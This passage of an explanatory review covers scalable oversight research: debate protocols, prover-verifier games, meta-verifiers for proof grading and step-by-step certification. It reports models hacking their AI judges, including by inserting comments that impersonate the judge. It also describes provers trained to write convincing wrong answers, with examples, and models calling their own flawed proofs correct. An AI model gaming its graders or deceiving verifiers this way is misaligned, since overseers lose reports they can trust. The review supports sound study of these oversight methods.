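In their recipe for such an argument, the debater starts with an answer that may be false. The debater then picks a supporting claim that is probably true if the answer is right and has a 50% chance of being true if the answer is wrong. If the answer is wrong, repeating this step many times gives the debater enough plausible false claims to defend it.

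Spot checks rarely expose the trick. If an argument has 1,000 steps and one mistake, checking 50 random steps finds the mistake only 5 percent of the time. The judge also can't side with whoever says there is an error somewhere, because a dishonest debater can say the same about a long honest argument. Barnes and Christiano conclude that debate can support only arguments that are short enough to search or robust enough to survive a few mistakes. They think many important decisions have no such argument, partly because experts often know things from experience that they can't break down into steps for a layperson.

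One reply is to require a complete argument from the start. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, designed debates in which the honest side can win with a polynomial number of steps, even if the dishonest side uses exponentially many. Unlike the halving method, theirs also works for systems that behave partly at random. But the debaters must write out the whole argument in a form that people can judge. For a large program, that would mean documenting how and why every piece of the code works.

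The 2025 paper by Brown-Cohen and colleagues instead changes who has to find the flaw. In *prover-estimator debate*, Alice breaks a claim into smaller claims and Bob estimates the probability that each is true. Alice then picks one of Bob's probabilities and argues that it is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that smaller claim. If neither can find a flaw, Bob wins.

Suppose Alice's argument needs 100 independent claims to be true, and one of them is false, but neither debater knows which. Bob can give each claim a probability of 99 percent. The chance that all of them are true is then 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 percent, so the argument fails. To defend it, Alice would have to show that one of Bob's probabilities is clearly wrong. But all except one are off by only one percentage point, and Alice can't identify the exception.

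An honest Alice with 100 true claims has the same problem, so this method also rejects some correct arguments. Brown-Cohen and colleagues require an argument to be *stable*, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of its parts don't overturn its conclusion. They prove that an honest Alice can win with a stable argument. An honest Bob can win on average against a false argument, stable or not, using computing power comparable to Alice's. Alice needs only one stable argument, but some true claims may not have one that is practical to find, and a model would earn no reward for those claims.

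The first version of the paper defined stability in a way that made its main theorem false. Three of its authors found and fixed the error, and the July 2026 version has the corrected proof. The theorem describes what happens when both sides play well, but it doesn't show whether training produces such players.

### Experiments with debate

Early experiments tested whether debate helps a judge, without training anyone on the verdicts. According to *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), short debates didn't improve accuracy on reading questions in early tests. But judges did better with debate than with a single adviser when the debaters could see a text that the judges couldn't. The paper's own finding is that debate helps people correct their judgments but doesn't help weaker AI models do so. This is a problem for training, because people don't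 have time to judge every debate and AI models would have to judge most of them.

Debate does help some AI judges. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) tested five pairings of models on programming problems and visual puzzles, with one model proposing an answer and another criticising it. Debate raised the judge's F1 score by 7 to 16 points in three pairings but did not help in the other two. It could help only if the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, which is consistent with the requirement for a capable opponent.

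Kenton and colleagues trained a Gemini model with debate. Without debate, the model had learned to exploit its AI judge by inserting comments that impersonated the judge, writing in an authoritative tone and declaring problems flawed. With debate, a second model criticised each solution, using at most 100 words in one variant. Accuracy on new problems then stayed at its peak instead of falling, so the choice of when to stop training mattered less.

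Debate took longer to reach the peak. The researchers cut the learning rate to a quarter to keep the two-player training stable, and only half of each batch trained the model to write better solutions. Each side's win rate was also a poor measure of progress, because it can stay level while both sides keep changing their strategies. Other researchers have had less success preventing exploitation. *Humans Correct Their Judgments* cites another 2026 experiment in which debate training with a weaker judge improved mathematical accuracy but also taught the debaters to hack the judge.

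### Prover-verifier games

In debate training, the judge usually stays the same while the debaters improve. A *prover-verifier game* also trains the checker, using arguments written to fool it.

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, first trained a model from the GPT-4 family on school mathematics, rewarding it only for correct answers. It became more accurate, but it started solving each problem in several ways at once, and later in training its solutions became largely unintelligible. People had 45 seconds to judge whether a solution was correct. According to OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), they made nearly twice as many errors on these solutions as on less optimised ones.

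The researchers then trained a large prover and a small verifier in alternating rounds. The verifier typically had about a thousandth of the prover's pretraining compute. Each round had two stages:

1. The verifier learned to score correct solutions above incorrect ones, using examples from the original model and the provers of earlier rounds.
2. The prover wrote solutions to other problems in one of two roles. A *helpful* prover earned reward for correct solutions that the verifier scored highly, and a *sneaky* prover earned reward for incorrect solutions that it scored highly.

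A new verifier then trained on a mixture that included the latest sneaky solutions, so the same trick was less likely to work again. In one problem, Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna. A sneaky solution from the first round correctly worked out that Shawna is 9, but gave 5 × 9 as 36. A solution from the third round got the arithmetic right but multiplied Aliya's age by five instead of three, making Shawna 15 and her father 75.

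Over the rounds, sneaky provers needed more training to fool the verifier. The helpful prover became more accurate, and in a test with 75 people and almost 16,000 judgments, people judged its solutions faster and more accurately. By the end, its solutions were as easy to check as those of the original model, which had learned from human-written mathematics. People also seemed to find later sneaky solutions harder to catch, but this came from a pilot in which ten participants saw the rounds in order over a month, so practice or fatigue may have affected the result.

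Making solutions easier to check reduced accuracy. The helpful prover improved only about half as much as a model trained on correct answers alone, a loss that Kirchner and colleagues call a *legibility tax*. When the verifier had a ten-thousandth of the prover's compute, training became unstable and the solutions degenerated. A verifier as large as the prover didn't become harder to fool over the rounds, possibly because a prover of the same size could predict its mistakes.

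In *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, Kim and Lee (2026) avoid the legibility tax by splitting the work between two models. They train a *solver* only to get the right answer, and a *translator* to rewrite the solver's solution for the verifier without changing the answer. The translator loses reward for making a wrong answer convincing.

| Model | Accuracy on school mathematics |
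|---|---|
| Before training | 9.6% |
| Solver | 57.0% |
| Solver and translator | 56.9% |
| Ordinary prover-verifier game | 22.3% |

The translator kept almost all the solver's accuracy. But Kim and Lee didn't test whether people found the translations easier to check, so the experiment doesn't show that the combination keeps the benefit of the original game. They also note that their ordinary prover couldn't reason before writing its proof, which may partly explain its low score.

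Both experiments trained the verifier on problems with known answers. A program can already reward correct answers to such problems, so the game only makes the solutions easier to read. The game would be more useful if a model trained this way also wrote checkable arguments on questions without known answers, but neither experiment tested this.

### Checking the faults a grader reports

A mathematical proof in ordinary language has no final number to compare with an answer key, so Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, trained an AI verifier to grade it. The verifier lists the faults it finds, then gives 1 for a complete proof, 0.5 for a proof with minor errors or omissions, and 0 for a fundamentally flawed one. Mathematical experts graded the first training examples, and the verifier earned more reward the closer its grade was to theirs.

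The verifier could exploit this reward by giving a flawed proof the right grade but inventing the fault. The researchers therefore trained a *meta-verifier* to judge whether the reported faults were real and justified the grade, and multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's score. The average quality of the verifier's reports rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and its grades stayed as accurate as before. The meta-verifier also measured that quality, so some of the increase could come from reports that it scored too highly.

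The model that wrote the proofs also had to grade its own work. If s is the verifier's grade for the proof, s′ the model's own grade, and m the meta-verifier's score for the model's list of faults, then

reward = 0.76s + 0.24 × (1 − |s′ − s|) × m,

provided that the response follows the required format. The table assumes that m = 1.

| Verifier's grade | Model's own grade | Reward |
|---|---|---|
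| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.00 |

The model receives a higher reward for admitting a mistake in its proof than for hiding it, and the highest reward for fixing it. Before this training, the model tended to call its proofs correct even when the verifier could easily find mistakes in them.

As the proofs improved, their mistakes became harder to find, so the verifier needed new training examples. Shao and colleagues had it analyse each new proof many times and used repeated meta-verification to check whether the faults it reported were real. A proof received a low grade if enough of the analyses giving that grade were confirmed, and full marks if no analysis found a genuine fault. This process replaced human graders entirely in the last two rounds of training, and its grades agreed well with those of experts in spot checks.

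The finished model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. It scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, a university competition in which the best human score was 90. Human experts graded these proofs, so the results don't depend on the verifier's scores. The model revised its proofs for up to 16 rounds, stopping early if one passed 64 separate checks.

The method works because confirming a reported fault is easier than finding one, but when a report lists no faults, the meta-verifier has nothing to confirm. Repeating the analysis helps if the misses are independent. If each attempt has a 10 percent chance of catching a mistake, all 64 will miss it only about 0.1 percent of the time. But if the verifier can't detect that kind of mistake at all, every attempt will miss it, and the proof will enter the training data with full marks.

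### Grading every step

Another way to make an argument checkable is to split it into steps and have AI judges examine each one. Gupta, Slivinski and colleagues (2026) tested a system that does this, called Theoria, in *When Is Proof-Step Verification Worth Its Cost?* One model answers a question, and another rewrites the answer as a chain of small steps. Each step needs a reason, which can be a citation, a calculation or something given in the question. The system *certifies* the answer if every step passes. If a step fails, the system attempts some repairs and declines to answer if they don't work.

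Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes takes 16 steps in this format. In the published example, a judge rejected the second step because it shortened a label, but a filter for pedantic objections overrode the rejection. The certificate therefore means that the chain passed the system's rules, but it doesn't provide the guarantee of a machine-checked proof.

The main test used 100 graduate-level science questions, each run three times. The first answers were right 56.3 percent of the time. The system certified 35 percent of its attempts, and 87.6 percent of the certified answers matched the answer key. On competition mathematics, the system certified only 19 of 90 attempts, and 94.7 percent of those matched.

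Simple voting did almost as well. The researchers had a model answer each science question eight times, using about as many output tokens as Theoria, and kept an answer only if all eight attempts agreed. Voting also covered 35 percent of the questions, and 82.9 percent of the answers it kept were right. Theoria's accuracy was 4.8 percentage points higher, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −8.2 to 18.5, so either method could be more accurate. Voting produces no argument for its answers, though, so Theoria's extra value depends on whether its chains are sound.

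To test that, Gupta and colleagues gave the 105 certified chains to an outside AI auditor without the answer key. It accepted 71 of them, or 67.6 percent. A second auditor finished only 57 chains, and if a rejection by either auditor counts, the acceptance rate falls to 61.0 percent. The published totals imply this breakdown for the first auditor:

| | Auditor accepted the chain | Auditor rejected the chain |
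|---|---|---|
| Answer matched the key | 67 | 25 |
| Answer didn't match | 4 | 9 |

Some of the 25 rejected chains probably reached the right answer through bad reasoning, which can easily happen on a multiple-choice question. But Gupta and colleagues caution that a rejection can also come from missing context or the auditor's own mistake. The auditor saw a shortened version of each chain, and no person or proof checker decided whether its verdicts were right. The four acceptances in the bottom row also suggest that the auditor makes mistakes, because sound reasoning from correct premises shouldn't reach a wrong answer.

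Smaller open-weight models, also used as auditors, accepted about 89 to 94 percent of the same chains and agreed with each other no more than chance would predict (Cohen's kappa near zero). Kappa tends to be low when auditors accept nearly everything, since two that each accept 90 percent at random would agree 82 percent of the time. Even so, results differ so much between auditors that the share of sound chains could be well above or below 61 to 67.6 percent.

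The system's refusals are just as hard to interpret. In a separate run with a weaker configuration, 88 of 100 problems finished, and 52 of those ended because the rewriting model never produced a valid chain for a judge to read. Using certification as a training reward would penalise those answers for their format, whether or not the reasoning was sound.

Gupta and colleagues suggest translating some of the chains into Lean, having someone check the translated statements, and then using Lean's verdicts to test both the step judges and the outside auditors.
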